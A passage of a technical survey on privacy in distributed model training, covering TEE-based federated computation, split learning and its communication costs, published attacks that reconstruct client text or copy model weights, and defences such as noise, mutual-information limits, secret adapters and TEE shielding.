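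Each round adds an entry to a chain of records. The entry contains a hash of the previous entry and names a random group of phones to audit the next round. These phones check the TEE's attestation and sign only if they have never signed for the same point in the chain. The TEE continues once it has enough signatures, which must be more than half of the group. If the operator tries to run a round twice from the same point, honest auditors refuse to sign the second time, and there are too few corrupt auditors to replace them. When 10% of phones are corrupt and another 10% drop out, about 129 auditors are enough.

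Unlike Google's key service, this method can recover even after a total crash. Each phone does little extra work, and the amount doesn't grow with the number of participants. But the method requires a trusted registry of phones in which only a limited share are fake, while Google's guarantee holds even if every other participant is fake. The auditors check only the history and the identity of the code, so, as with Google's log, a person still has to read the code and decide whether it is safe. Takagi and Hasegawa tested a prototype, so there is no evidence yet of how the method would work across millions of real phones.

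| System | What the phone sends | What the TEE does | What an attacker gets by breaking the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's TEE-based system | Encrypted training data | Trains the model and adds noise | Training data |
| Papaya | Masked update and encrypted seed | Adds up the masks | Individual updates |
| Takagi and Hasegawa | Encrypted update | Adds up updates and adds noise | Individual updates and the noise |

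### Is it still federated learning?

Google's new system is not federated learning by the definition most researchers have used. The definition in the 2019 survey requires each client's raw data to be "stored locally and not exchanged or transferred". Google similarly described federated learning as a way of "keeping all the training data on device" when it introduced the idea to the public in 2017.

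In 2024, Daly and colleagues proposed a new definition of federated learning, based on whether clients control their data, which programs may use it, and how those programs anonymize the results, rather than on where the data is. Several of them, including Peter Kairouz and Brendan McMahan, had also worked on the 2019 survey. The group argues that users care about what others can learn from their data, and that the location of the computation is only a means of limiting this. It also points out that the company never sees any one device's information in either the old or the new system. In the new system, encryption and TEEs provide the protection that used to come from training on the phone.

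The argument has some merit, because reconstruction attacks show that keeping raw data on a device never guaranteed privacy, and users of the old system couldn't check what the server did with their updates. A definition of federated learning based on location would include a system that sends unprotected gradients but exclude one with a verifiable privacy guarantee.

But under the old definition, data never leaves the phone, so it stays there even if someone breaks every TEE in the data center. This difference could decide whether a hospital can take part, if its rules forbid patient records from leaving the building. *Confidential Federated Computations* proposes that institutions could also pool their data in central TEEs, which would be simpler to run but would break such a rule. The company behind the new definition also has an interest in it, because its own system needs it.

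Google's system doesn't fully meet the new definition either. The 2024 paper's goals for future systems included a readable summary of each program, a choice between individual programs, and the ability to withdraw data immediately or have it expire soon. The 2026 system lets people opt out, publishes its programs as Python code in a public log, and gives its keys an expiry date. But phone owners don't choose among the programs, and few could evaluate the code.

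Daly and colleagues concede in the 2024 paper that the label "federated" has never been enough to describe a system's privacy. A user or a hospital can learn more by asking what leaves the device and who can decrypt it. Many people who see only the term "federated learning" will assume that their data stays where it is. Adding "in TEEs" at least signals that this may no longer be true.

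## How split learning divides a model between device and server

On-device federated learning requires every client to run the whole model, and many can't. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *SplitLite* that fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a fairly small language model, takes more than 16 GB of GPU memory even with a LoRA adapter. In split learning, most of the layers stay on a server, so the client needs less memory and never receives most of the model.

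In *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*, Gupta and Raskar (2018) described the method for fields such as health care and finance, where organizations have private data but little computing power. They also wanted the server's owner to choose the model's design and keep some of the weights needed to use it.

### One training step, message by message

With a single cut, a training step goes as follows:

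1. The device runs a batch through its layers, which produces the activations at the cut.
2. It sends the activations and the labels to the server.
3. The server runs the remaining layers, computes the loss, and goes backward through its own layers, updating them.
4. At the cut, it sends the device the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, which has as many numbers as the activations themselves.
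5. The device continues the backward pass and updates its layers.

If $\theta$ stands for the device's weights, $s$ for the activations at the cut and $L$ for the loss, the device calculates

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial s}$$

The device can compute the first factor from its own layers, and the server sends the second. This is ordinary backpropagation with a network connection between two of the layers, so with one device, split learning produces the same model as training on a single machine.

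### Two cuts keep the labels on the device

In step 2 the device sends the server its labels, which for a language model amount to the text itself. A second cut avoids this by leaving both the head (the first few layers) and the tail (the last few layers and the part that predicts the next token) on the device, with the body in between on the server. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) calls this arrangement U-shaped.

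Each training step now requires four transfers between the device and the server. The device sends the head's activations to the server, which returns the body's activations. The device then runs the tail, computes the loss from its own labels, and sends the server the gradient at the second cut. The server backpropagates this gradient through the body and sends the device the gradient at the first cut. The labels stay on the device, but the server can often reconstruct the input text from the activations alone.

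Freezing the body doesn't reduce this traffic. Jin and colleagues train only the head and tail, but the gradient still has to pass through the body to reach the head. If the device trained only the tail, the gradient could stop there, and two crossings would be enough.

Vepakomma and colleagues also describe a version for institutions that hold different data about the same patients. A radiology center and a pathology laboratory each run their own first layers, and the server joins the two sets of activations before running its own layers.

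### Several clients, in sequence or in parallel

In Gupta and Raskar's original method, clients take turns training. Each client fetches the latest device-side weights from the previous client, either directly or as an encrypted file on a server, and trains on its own data. The result is the same as training on one machine that sees the data in the same order, but the other clients sit idle while one trains.

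*SplitFed* (Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues, 2020) combined split learning with federated averaging so that clients can work at the same time. Each client runs its own copy of the device-side layers and exchanges activations and gradients with the main server. A second server then averages the clients' layers and sends the result back to all of them. In one version, the main server runs a separate copy of its own layers for each client and averages the copies. In the other, it keeps a single copy and updates it after each client, in random order.

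Thapa and colleagues give formulas for the time that one pass over all the data takes. When clients take turns, communication takes

$$\frac{2\,(pq + \beta K |W|)}{R}$$

where $p$ is the total number of examples, $q$ the size of one example's activations, $K$ the number of clients, $|W|$ the size of the model, $\beta$ the share of it on the device, and $R$ the speed of each client's connection. In parallel, communication takes $1/K$ of that time, plus a little for the averaging. Ten clients therefore finish their transfers in a tenth of the time, provided the server's own connection can keep up.

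Training with several clients can also go wrong in new ways. Liu and colleagues point out that a model passed from client to client may forget what it learned from earlier ones. In parallel training, the server's layers learn from every client's batches while each device's layers learn from only one client's, so the two parts can become mismatched. Server memory is another constraint, but clients that train adapters can all share one frozen copy of the body.

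### What each party holds and could steal

A device holds its data, the head and, if the model is cut twice, the tail. It never receives the server's layers, which is why split learning is said to protect weights. How much of the model stays secret depends on where the cuts fall. In *SplitCom*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave each device the first three and last three layers. That was 6 of the 48 layers in GPT-2 XLarge, but 6 of the 12 in GPT-2 Small.

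Someone who steals the head and tail can't run the model without the body, but a dishonest client could try to train a replacement. *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that does this using the gradients the server returns. When the server held five layers of a small image model, the copy was more than 90% accurate, less than 2% below the original. Dozens of large transformer layers would probably be much harder to copy.

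The server's operator is in a stronger position. In *From Prompts to Responses* (Gu, Ye and Liu, 2026), the model's owner runs the server and gives the data's owner the head and tail. The operator therefore has the original versions of both, which fine-tuning usually changes only slightly. If the same server averages the clients' parts, as in Jin and colleagues' system, the operator also has the current versions, and therefore the complete fine-tuned model. Thapa and colleagues' second server prevents this only if its operator doesn't share what it receives.

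A client that starts with a secret head of its own risks exposing the head's weights as well as its data. *UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021) showed that a server that knows only the design of the client's layers can build a working copy of them without the client noticing. Gupta and Raskar had argued that the server couldn't work out the head's weights, because 4,096 neurons in a layer can be in so many equivalent orders that trying one per second would take longer than the age of the universe. But an attacker doesn't have to try the orders one by one.

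After training, the owner can keep the model split to protect the body. The device then needs the server for every token it generates, but each transfer between them is only about 8 KB for a model with a width of 4,096.

### The cost of sending activations

Training involves far more data than generating one token at a time. For a batch of 8 texts with 1,024 tokens each, a model of width 4,096 and 16-bit numbers, one crossing takes

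$$8 \times 1{,}024 \times 4{,}096 \times 2\ \text{bytes} \approx 67\ \text{MB}$$

With two cuts and all parts in training, the four crossings add up to about 268 MB per step.

A federated client that trains an adapter sends much less. With rank 16 on two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 in each of 32 layers, the adapter has

$$32 \times 2 \times 16 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) \approx 8.4\ \text{million}$$

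parameters, or about 17 MB. The client uploads it once per round, however many steps the round contains. In a round of 100 steps, the split learning client would exchange almost 27 GB.

*SplitLite* uses average 5G speeds of 30.6 megabits per second for uploads and 166.8 for downloads. At those speeds, each upload in the example takes 17.5 seconds and each download takes 3.2, so the two uploads and two downloads in a step take about 41 seconds. A thousand steps would require 11.5 hours of communication, plus computation time. A hospital with a connection of one gigabit per second would spend about 2 seconds per step on communication.

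Early comparisons favored split learning more because federated clients sent the whole model. Vepakomma and colleagues compared the two on an image model. With 100 clients, each client transferred 6 GB under split learning and 3 GB under federated learning. With 500 clients, the figures were 1.2 GB and 2.4 GB. Split learning's traffic fell more because it depends mainly on how much data each client has, and the same dataset was divided among more clients. In another test, split learning reduced the computation on each client from 29.4 trillion operations to 0.15 trillion.

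Adapters have removed most of split learning's bandwidth advantage, since they shrink the updates a federated client sends but not the activations a split-learning client sends. For language models, the better reasons to choose split learning are now the device's limited memory and the owner's wish to withhold the body of the model.

### Where to put the cut

In many image models, the size of the activations changes from layer to layer, so moving the cut can reduce traffic. Liu and colleagues note that this doesn't work in a transformer, where every layer has the same width. A cut after layer 2 therefore sends as much data as a cut after layer 20.

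The choice therefore depends on the device's capacity and on whether protecting the weights or the data matters more. A longer head usually makes the activations harder to trace back to the input, so a hospital that wants to protect its records will prefer one. Thapa and colleagues warn that a small client-side network makes the input easier to recover. But a longer head also takes more memory and computation on the device, and it puts more of the model in the client's hands, so a company that wants to protect its weights will prefer a short one.

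Clients don't all have to cut the model at the same layer. In one *SplitLite* test, four clients cut it after the third layer and two after the second. Compared with a uniform cut, accuracy changed by between −2.1 and +4.4 percentage points, with no clear pattern across tasks.

### Compressing the activations

Using fewer bits per number reduces traffic, but a transformer's activations range so widely that coarse rounding can ruin them. When Li, Tang and colleagues rounded activations to 4 bits in the *SplitCom* tests, training collapsed.

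Their two systems instead rely on repetition. Fine-tuning often goes through the same texts several times, and an adapter changes the model so little that a text produces almost the same activations on each pass. In *SplitCom*, the device compares the new activations with a compact record of the old ones and uploads the new ones only if the similarity falls below a threshold, such as 0.98. Otherwise the server reuses its stored copy. The two-cut version applies the same rule to all four crossings.

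*SplitLite* approximates the change since the last pass with two thin matrices, much like a LoRA adapter, and sends those. For a text of $S$ tokens and a model of width $E$, a rank-$\kappa$ approximation takes $\kappa(S+E)$ numbers instead of $SE$. With 1,024 tokens, a width of 4,096 and $\kappa = 16$, that is about 2% as many. The system then rounds these numbers to 4 bits for activations and 8 bits for gradients.

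The table compares both systems with uncompressed split learning. For *SplitCom*, it shows the highest-quality version that combines reuse with 8-bit rounding. Quality means BLEU score (overlap with reference texts) for the GPT-2 models and accuracy for the others.

| System | Model and cuts | Traffic left after compression | Hours | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SplitCom* | GPT-2 XLarge, two cuts | 4.9% | 100.5 → 14.4 | 69.2 → 71.6 |
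| *SplitCom* | GPT-2 Small, two cuts | 6.3% | 110.3 → 11.1 | 69.6 → 61.6 |
| *SplitLite* | Llama-3.2-3B, one cut | 19.1% | 21.1 → 4.5 | 82.9% → 84.8% |
| *SplitLite* | Qwen-2.5-3B, one cut | 11.4% | 14.4 → 2.6 | 83.2% → 82.9% |

The *SplitCom* tests used ten small NVIDIA Jetson computers with 8 GB of memory each and a server with four RTX 4090 GPUs. On another dataset, adding a second cut increased the time for uncompressed training of GPT-2 XLarge from about 2.5 hours per pass to 5. Compression did little harm to the larger model but made the smaller one clearly worse.

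For Llama-3.2-3B, *SplitLite* reduced total traffic from 437 to 83 GiB. The reported times combine measured computing time with communication time calculated from the 5G speeds. The run probably covered only part of the dataset. Storing activations and gradients for all of it would take about 100 GB per client, which few phones could spare, and the six clients would have had to exchange 600 GB to fill that storage, far more than the reported 83 GiB. The tests split the model at only one point and used only classification tasks, in which the label is a category and doesn't reveal the text.

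Both systems have to send everything in full on the first pass. The *SplitLite* runs made 30 passes, so the first pass accounted for little of the uncompressed total. With three passes, at least a third of the traffic would remain, and with only one, reuse would save nothing.

Liu and colleagues describe other savings that don't depend on repetition. A device can leave out the padding that makes all texts in a batch equally long, which loses no information. It can also freeze its own layers. The server then doesn't need to send gradients back, and the device can send the next batch without waiting.

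## What split learning reveals, and the defences

Even with two cuts, the server has the head's activations, the body's output and the tail's gradient, and any one of the three can be enough to recover most of the client's text.

### Four kinds of attack

The server's operator can train a decoder to turn the client's activations back into text. The operator runs other text through a copy of the head to get matching pairs of text and activations, then trains a small network on those pairs to translate activations into tokens. The operator can also search for the client's text directly, by guessing an input, running it through the copy, and adjusting the guess until its activations match the client's.

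Gradient matching starts from the other end of the model. The gradient that the client sends back depends on its labels, and therefore on its text. Suppose the tail is just the output layer, with a matrix $W$ that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The gradient at one position is then

$$g = W^{\top}(p - y)$$

where $p$ lists the predicted probabilities and $y$ is 1 for the true next token and 0 for all others. The server computed the tail's input, so with a copy of $W$ it can calculate $p$ and solve for $W^{\top}y$, which is the row of the true token. Real tails usually have more layers, and fine-tuning changes them, so the attacker has to search for labels that produce the same gradient, as in the attacks on federated learning. The search is easier here because the server already knows the order of the positions.

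The attacker can often infer the labels without any gradient. The tail predicts the next token from the body's output, so the server can feed that output into its own copy of the tail and read off the predictions. Jin and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.2-3B with conversations about mental health. The predictions scored 0.65 on ROUGE-1, which measures shared words on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.12 on short banking requests. The attack on the conversations improved as training went on, because fine-tuning teaches the model to predict the text the attacker wants.

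In these three attacks, the server follows the procedure and only analyses what it sees. In hijacking, it sends false gradients that train the client's head to expose its input. Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020), in *Unleashing the Tiger*, introduced the attack, in which the server does three things at once:

1. It trains a pilot network and a decoder on public data, so that the decoder can reverse whatever the pilot does.
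2. It trains a third network, the discriminator, to tell the pilot's outputs from the client's activations.
3. It sends the client gradients that push the head towards activations the discriminator mistakes for the pilot's.

Once the activations from the client's head resemble the pilot's, the decoder works on them too. The attacker doesn't need to know the head's design, its weights or even the task. The public data only has to be of the same kind as the client's, such as other faces if the client trains on faces.

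Hijacking remains possible with a second cut because the server still supplies the head's gradient. Freezing the head prevents hijacking because the client then ignores that gradient. But if the frozen head came from the server, the operator has an exact copy of it, which makes ordinary inversion easier.

### Why fine-tuning a public model is especially risky

When a client fine-tunes a public language model, the server's operator has the original weights of the head and tail. The client's versions stay close enough to these that the operator can use the originals in an attack.

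Qin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks*, call this the "not-too-far" property. To test it, they trained the client's parts of Llama 2 on programming tasks for up to 24,000 steps before the main fine-tuning began. This moved the client's weights further from the originals, but an attack that used the originals recovered text just as well, scoring 95 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, compared with 93 without the extra training. An attack using the original Llama 2 weights also worked on Vicuna, a model that others had fine-tuned from Llama 2. Comparisons with image models suggest that the property may be specific to language models.

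### BiSR

Qin and colleagues' attack, BiSR, combines activation inversion with gradient matching. A decoder first turns the activations into a draft of the text. The attacker then corrects the draft by gradient matching, using it as the initial guess at the labels. Finally, the attacker converts the corrected draft into embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens), adjusts them until they reproduce the client's activations, and looks up the nearest tokens. The draft matters because gradient matching and the adjustment of the embeddings both easily get stuck when they start from a random guess.

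The attacker in their tests knew the model's design and original weights but not the client's current ones. The decoder trained on news articles in which the researchers had replaced names and other sensitive details. For Llama 2, the client held the first 6 and last 5 of the 32 layers and trained LoRA adapters on two texts at a time. The table shows the ROUGE-L scores.

| Private text | Decoder only | With gradient matching | Full attack |
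|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive details in news articles | 95.7 | 96.8 | 99.6 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 95.9 | 96.3 | 98.5 |
| Math problems | 85.4 | 90.8 | 96.0 |
| Questions about everyday physics | 82.8 | 89.3 | 95.8 |
| Programming tasks | 65.1 | 83.0 | 92.6 |

The full attack scored between 86.5 and 100 across Llama 2, GPT-2 Large and ChatGLM3-6B. The attacker doesn't need to know the real names in advance. A decoder trained on articles with substitute names scored 96 on sensitive details, while one trained on articles with the names masked scored 74.

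Larger batches weakened both searches but not the decoder. A federated client sends one gradient for a whole batch, which mixes the texts together, but a split learning client sends separate activations for each text.

### Recovering both prompts and responses

Clients may also keep using the split model after training, when there are no gradients to exploit. Gu and colleagues attack the model at this stage in *From Prompts to Responses*. The client sends a private prompt through the model, which generates a private response, and the server tries to recover both.

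The attacker first guesses the response by feeding the body's output into the original tail, and guesses the prompt using a decoder like BiSR's. A search then refines both guesses by matching activations, 50 tokens at a time. The search can work in pieces because a token's activations in these models depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the attacker can solve the first 50 tokens without knowing the rest. Methods that search for the whole text at once did much worse on long texts.

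Gu and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on financial, medical and general questions. The client held the first four and last four layers. The attacker had all the original weights, the fine-tuned middle layers, and 50 examples from the client's own dataset. Assuming the attacker has those examples is generous, but the final result changed little with fewer. Averaged over prompts and responses, the attack's BLEU score ranged from 0.80 to 0.985, compared with 0.32 to 0.85 for BiSR without its gradient step.

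Giving the client more layers helped only a little. With three layers at each end of Llama-3.2-3B, the attack scored 0.95 on financial questions. With six, it still scored 0.73, although the client then had to run 12 of the model's 28 layers.

### Adding noise

The most familiar defence is to limit the size of the activations and add random noise before the device sends them. This is a form of local differential privacy, so it needs far more noise than protecting only a sum across many users.

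The noise in Qin and colleagues' tests ruined the model but was too small to give a useful privacy guarantee. By their definition, the privacy loss ε ranged from 14,000 down to 8,000, which makes the formal bound practically meaningless. As ε fell over that range, Llama 2's perplexity rose from 32 to 269, while the best attack's ROUGE-L score fell only from 76 to 61.

Attackers can also adapt to noise. Qin and colleagues trained several decoders on different noise levels and added a network that sets how much weight each one gets. They also read the activations three layers later, inside the server's part of the model, because a model trained with noise learns to filter it out.

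Jin and colleagues explain why adjusting the noise can't solve the problem. The activations have to contain enough information for the tail to predict the next token, and the server has a copy of the tail. Noise strong enough to stop the server from predicting tokens with its copy would also stop the training from working.

### Limiting mutual information

Mutual information measures how much the activations reveal about the text. Gu and colleagues' defence, ADMI, limits it with a small network at the first cut. For each activation vector, the network outputs a list of means $\mu_j$ and standard deviations $\sigma_j$, draws random numbers from those distributions, and turns them into the vector that the client sends. The training loss includes the penalty

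$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \ln \sigma_j^2 - 1\right)$$

which is zero only when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1, so that the random numbers contain nothing about the text. The model can't learn from pure noise, so training settles on a compromise. A second penalty pushes the tail away from its original version, so that the server's copy no longer predicts the responses.

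On financial questions with Llama-3.2-3B, this defence cut the best attack's score from 0.87 to 0.04 and lowered answer quality only slightly. It worked much less well for Qwen2.5-7B on general questions, where Gu and colleagues' own elaborate attack recovered the responses with a score of 0.49, and the simpler attack of feeding the body's output into the original tail scored 0.76. The defence also made training take 27 to 57% longer and generation 18 to 25% slower.

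An older method, NoPeek, penalizes the statistical correlation between the input and the activations. In Qin and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 Large, increasing the penalty from its lowest to its highest setting reduced the best attack's score from 81 to 55 but raised perplexity from 5 to 93.

### Mixing, permuting and rotating

*The Art of Mixology* proposes to disguise activations by mixing them. Others reorder the numbers in each activation vector $h$, or rotate the vector by multiplying it by a secret matrix $Q$:

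$$h' = hQ$$

Reordering is a special case of this. If the server undoes the rotation exactly, the model loses no accuracy. But the server must hold the rotation matrix $Q$ to do that, so the method protects only against somebody who taps the network, as Politis and Pappas (2026) point out in *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*. They also cite a 2025 attack that broke permutation-based schemes for private inference on another party's server.

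Even on the network the protection is limited, because a rotation preserves the lengths of vectors and the angles between them. In one test, a simple decoder recovered 3.7% of tokens from rotated traffic. An attacker who knows some of the text can do better by using it to work out the rotation. When a 27-billion-parameter model was split after its first layer, about 260 known examples were enough to recover half the tokens. Changing the rotation often would limit this attack, but in a test on a different model, changing it every 16 tokens reduced generation speed by 63%.

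### Secret adapters

Jin and colleagues' defence, PrivPair, uses two small networks that never leave the client. The first disguises the head's activations before the client sends them to the body, and the second converts the body's output into a form the tail can use. The client trains the two networks together on public text before fine-tuning. The first learns to make the body's output useless to a copy of the tail, and the second learns to restore the output the model would have produced without the disguise.

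The body stays frozen because it would otherwise adapt to the disguised activations. The client can therefore discard the two networks after training, and the server still has a complete, working model.

Accuracy changed little compared with unprotected split learning, by between −4.5 and +0.9 percentage points across four models and two classification tasks. The whole process, including the initial training of the two networks, took about 40% longer.

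The table compares the defences in selected tests. The last column gives ROUGE-1 scores from Jin and colleagues and BLEU scores from Gu and colleagues.

| Defence | Study and test | Task score, without → with | Best attack, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on activations | Jin and colleagues, banking requests, Llama-3.2-3B | 64% → 49% | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| NoPeek | Same test | 64% → 45% | 1.00 → 0.94 |
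| Secret adapters | Same test | 64% → 62% | 1.00 → 0.00 |
| Secret adapters | Jin and colleagues, mental health conversations, Ministral-3-14B | 0.40 → 0.40 | 1.00 → 0.27 |
| Noise on activations | Gu and colleagues, financial questions, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.56 → 0.55 | 0.87 → 0.72 |
| ADMI | Same test | 0.56 → 0.52 | 0.87 → 0.04 |
| ADMI | Gu and colleagues, general questions, Qwen2.5-7B, responses only | 0.18 → 0.16 | 0.98 → 0.76 |

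BiSR was the strongest attack on PrivPair, but its decoder had been trained on undisguised activations. Jin and colleagues argue that an attacker couldn't retrain it, because that would require pairs of known text and disguised activations, and the disguising network never leaves the client. This holds only if the server can't get such pairs another way. In their federated test, groups of eight clients shared the same two networks, so one dishonest client could have given the server as many pairs as it needed. An operator could also use the published method to train similar networks, then test whether a decoder trained for those networks works on the client's activations.

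### Detecting a hijacking server

A client can defend itself against hijacking by checking the gradients it receives. In the original attack, the server ignores the labels, so a client can send a batch with deliberately wrong labels and see whether the gradients change as they should. *SplitGuard* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021) introduced one of the first methods for clients to detect the attack during training.

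*SplitOut* (2023) instead uses a passive check, in which the client runs a standard outlier-detection algorithm to distinguish a hijacker's gradients from those of honest training. The check identified the known hijacking attacks with almost perfect accuracy, as well as one designed to evade the earlier method. It needs some extra computing power on the client but doesn't alter the model, so it doesn't reduce accuracy.

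Hijacking takes many steps to work, so a client that notices it early can stop before the server recovers much. But detection can't help against a server that decodes the activations while sending correct gradients. For language models, this kind of decoding is the greater danger, because an operator with the original weights has little reason to risk a detectable attack.

### When a weak attack makes a defence look strong

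How strong a defence appears depends heavily on the attack used to test it. At the weakest noise setting in Qin and colleagues' tests, a decoder trained on clean activations scored 32. A decoder trained on noisy activations scored 55, and adding gradient matching raised the score to 76. Researchers who tried only the first decoder could have concluded that the noise worked fairly well.

Politis and Pappas looked for errors of this kind in four of their own sets of experiments. In one, the client hid its real texts among decoys. Tests on the activations alone suggested this was safe. But the client's loss excluded the decoys, so the decoys' gradients were exactly zero, and the server could pick out the real texts in all 4,096 batches they inspected per run. An attack that also used the gradients exceeded the leakage limit they had set. Clipping the gradients and adding noise hid which texts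 were real with little harm to the model's performance, but they didn't test this fix against stronger reconstruction attacks.

An indexing error in the second series meant that the test compared each activation with the following token instead of the current one. It therefore measured how well an attacker could predict the next word, not whether the activations concealed the current word. The same review found that a small model trained by the client alone beat the split model in all six comparisons, so the server's layers had contributed nothing worth protecting.

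In the third series, Politis and Pappas examined 19 configurations with 24 kinds of leakage test. A test qualified only if it detected a known leak in an unprotected model and found nothing in shuffled data. Only 4 of the 24 qualified, so finding no leak with the other 20 doesn't show that a defence works. One reliable test is enough to show that a defence fails, however, and the four found leaks in 13 configurations. The other six configurations failed because the model became too inaccurate or gained too little from the server. The fourth series used rebuilt tests on seven defences based on noise or coarser rounding, and all seven leaked.

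They also warn that a low estimate of mutual information does not prove privacy. A common type of estimator gives a lower bound, so the true value can be much higher. In their simplest example, a client sends each byte unprotected, which reveals all 8 bits, but a badly chosen estimator still returns zero. ADMI's penalty is an upper bound, so a small enough value would limit what any attacker could recover. But the server recovered Qwen's responses too well for the value to have been small there.

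Politis and Pappas chose these cases after they knew the results, so their paper doesn't show how common such errors are in other people's work, but it suggests what a fair test needs. The attacker should see every message the server sees, including gradients, and have all the weights and keys the server would have. Researchers should check that the attack works on an unprotected model and that it targets the right token. They should report the worst session as well as the average, because recovery from rotated traffic averaged 3.7% but reached 5.7% in one session. They should also measure accuracy in the same runs and compare it with that of a model trained without the server's help.

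Tests of a defence should also assume that the attacker knows how it works and can retrain against it. PrivPair has the best published combination of accuracy and protection among these defences, but its main test used a decoder trained without any disguised activations. A hospital considering PrivPair should ask for a test with a decoder retrained on them before using it with patient records.

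## Keeping the model secret from the devices that train or run it

Split learning keeps most of a model off the client's device. If the client instead trains or runs the whole model locally, the data can stay there, but the client can copy the weights.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *TZ-LLM* that most mobile apps leave their models unprotected. The others encrypt the model file but leave the weights readable in memory while the model runs.

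### The whole model in a phone's protected memory

Many phones have a TEE called Arm TrustZone, which separates a small protected system from the ordinary operating system and its apps. Engineers designed such systems for small programs, and language models need much more memory. Llama 3 8B takes up 8 GB at one byte per weight, while current phones have at most 24 GB. Permanently reserving 8 GB for the protected system would leave too little memory for everything else.

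Allocating the protected memory only when somebody uses the model causes a delay. TrustZone can protect only a few unbroken blocks of memory, so the phone must move other apps' data before it can read and decrypt the weights. On the small computer Wang and colleagues tested, these steps and starting the software took 11.6 seconds. Processing a 512-token prompt then took 164 seconds because the protected system had to use the CPU, as phones normally leave their AI accelerator, the NPU, to ordinary apps.

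*TZ-LLM* shortens both delays. A language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so the system can load and decrypt the next layers while the processor runs the current ones. After the answer, it frees memory starting from the last layer, which keeps the protected memory in one continuous block and leaves the first layers ready for the next prompt. The system also lets the TEE use the NPU temporarily. Only about 1,000 lines of the NPU's control software run inside the TEE, and the rest, which handles scheduling and power, stays outside.

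The first word of an answer took 5 to 28% longer on average than on an unprotected system that also loaded the model from storage, and later words came 1 to 5% more slowly. Compared with an unprotected model already in memory, the first word could take more than eight times as long, though the difference was at most 19% for 512-token prompts. Decrypting layers as they are needed doesn't reduce peak memory use, because all the weights stay in protected memory while the model generates its answer.

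Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks and known side channels. TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, so someone who reads the memory chips directly gets the weights. This is a serious gap on a phone, because the developer is trying to keep the weights from the person who holds the device. The tests covered only inference, and training would also need protected memory for activations, gradients and optimizer state. But the backward pass also uses the layers in a fixed order, so the same loading method could probably work for training a small adapter.

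### Shielding part of the model

*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports that running a whole neural network in a TEE without an accelerator can be about 50 times slower. Many researchers therefore tried to protect only the most sensitive part of the network and run the rest on an ordinary GPU. Some shielded the first layers, some the last, some a random selection from the middle, and some the largest 1% of the weights. One design shielded only the simple steps between matrix multiplications and scrambled the weights outside the TEE.

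Zhang and colleagues tested one design of each kind and found that none worked well. Their attacker took the exposed weights, filled in the missing ones from the public model that the developer had fine-tuned, and trained the combined model on the protected model's answers to queries. The number of queries was less than 1% of the number of original training examples. The resulting copies were about 3.8 to 3.9 times as accurate as copies made without any of the exposed weights, compared with 4.2 times for copies of a completely unprotected model.

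The attack works because fine-tuning spreads what a model learns across all its layers and, as in split learning, leaves the weights close to those of the public model. Shielding more of the model helps, but the amount needed varied so much between models and datasets that a developer would have to test each combination.

Zhang and colleagues' design, TEESlice, separates the secret part of a model from the public part before training. The developer leaves a public model unchanged, adds small private pieces to it and trains only those pieces. On the device, the private pieces run inside the TEE and the public model runs on the GPU. In their tests, the combined model was as hard to copy as a fully shielded one, with no loss of accuracy and less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier partial designs. This seems the soundest form of partial shielding, but it can't help a company whose base model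 is secret.

### Scrambling the exposed weights

Other designs put all the large matrices outside the TEE in scrambled form. The GPU multiplies its input $X$ by a scrambled matrix, and the TEE corrects the result. The safest scrambling would add a completely random matrix $R$ to the weights $W$, but the TEE would then have to calculate $XR$ to remove it, which takes as much computation as $XW$ itself. Designers therefore use scrambling that takes little computation to undo.

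Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, show that the scrambling in seven published designs fits one formula:

$$\widetilde{W} = (W + S + L)\,D\,\Pi$$

$S$ changes a few scattered entries, $L$ adds a low-rank pattern, $D$ rescales each column, and $\Pi$ shuffles the columns. None of these hides the directions of the columns well. Suppose the scrambling doubles a secret column from (3, 4) to (6, 8), which points the same way. The corresponding column in the public base model might be (3.1, 3.9). An attacker can match the two by their angle, put the secret column back in its place and shrink it to about the right length. $L$ disturbs the directions, but many designs replace $L$ regularly as a precaution, and an attacker who records four versions can work out what changed and remove it.

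The table shows the accuracy of the copies in four of the tests. The scrambling in the third column combines all four changes.

| Model and task | Copy made from the real weights | From scrambled weights | Without the weights | With the new scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, 100 kinds of image | 90.4% | 90.6% | 68.4% | 53.4% |
| BERT-Base, whether one sentence follows from another | 84.7% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 35.9% |
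| Qwen2.5-0.5B, positive or negative reviews | 94.1% | 92.4% | 51.2% | 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, whether one sentence follows from another | 91.4% | 89.3% | 72.4% | 74.7% |

The last column shows results for Zhou and colleagues' own scheme, which blends columns with one another and does the same with rows. On average, the attack did no better against this scheme than copying without the weights, but it still gained almost 16 percentage points on the review task. They tested the scheme only against their existing attack, which relies on column directions, and they don't claim the scheme would resist an attack designed for it.

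Scrambling is also slow in their prototype. One of BERT-Base's 12 layers took about 0.9 seconds. The GPU spent 5 milliseconds of that calculating, and most of the rest was spent moving data in and out of the TEE and undoing the scrambling. The earlier designs they measured took about as long.

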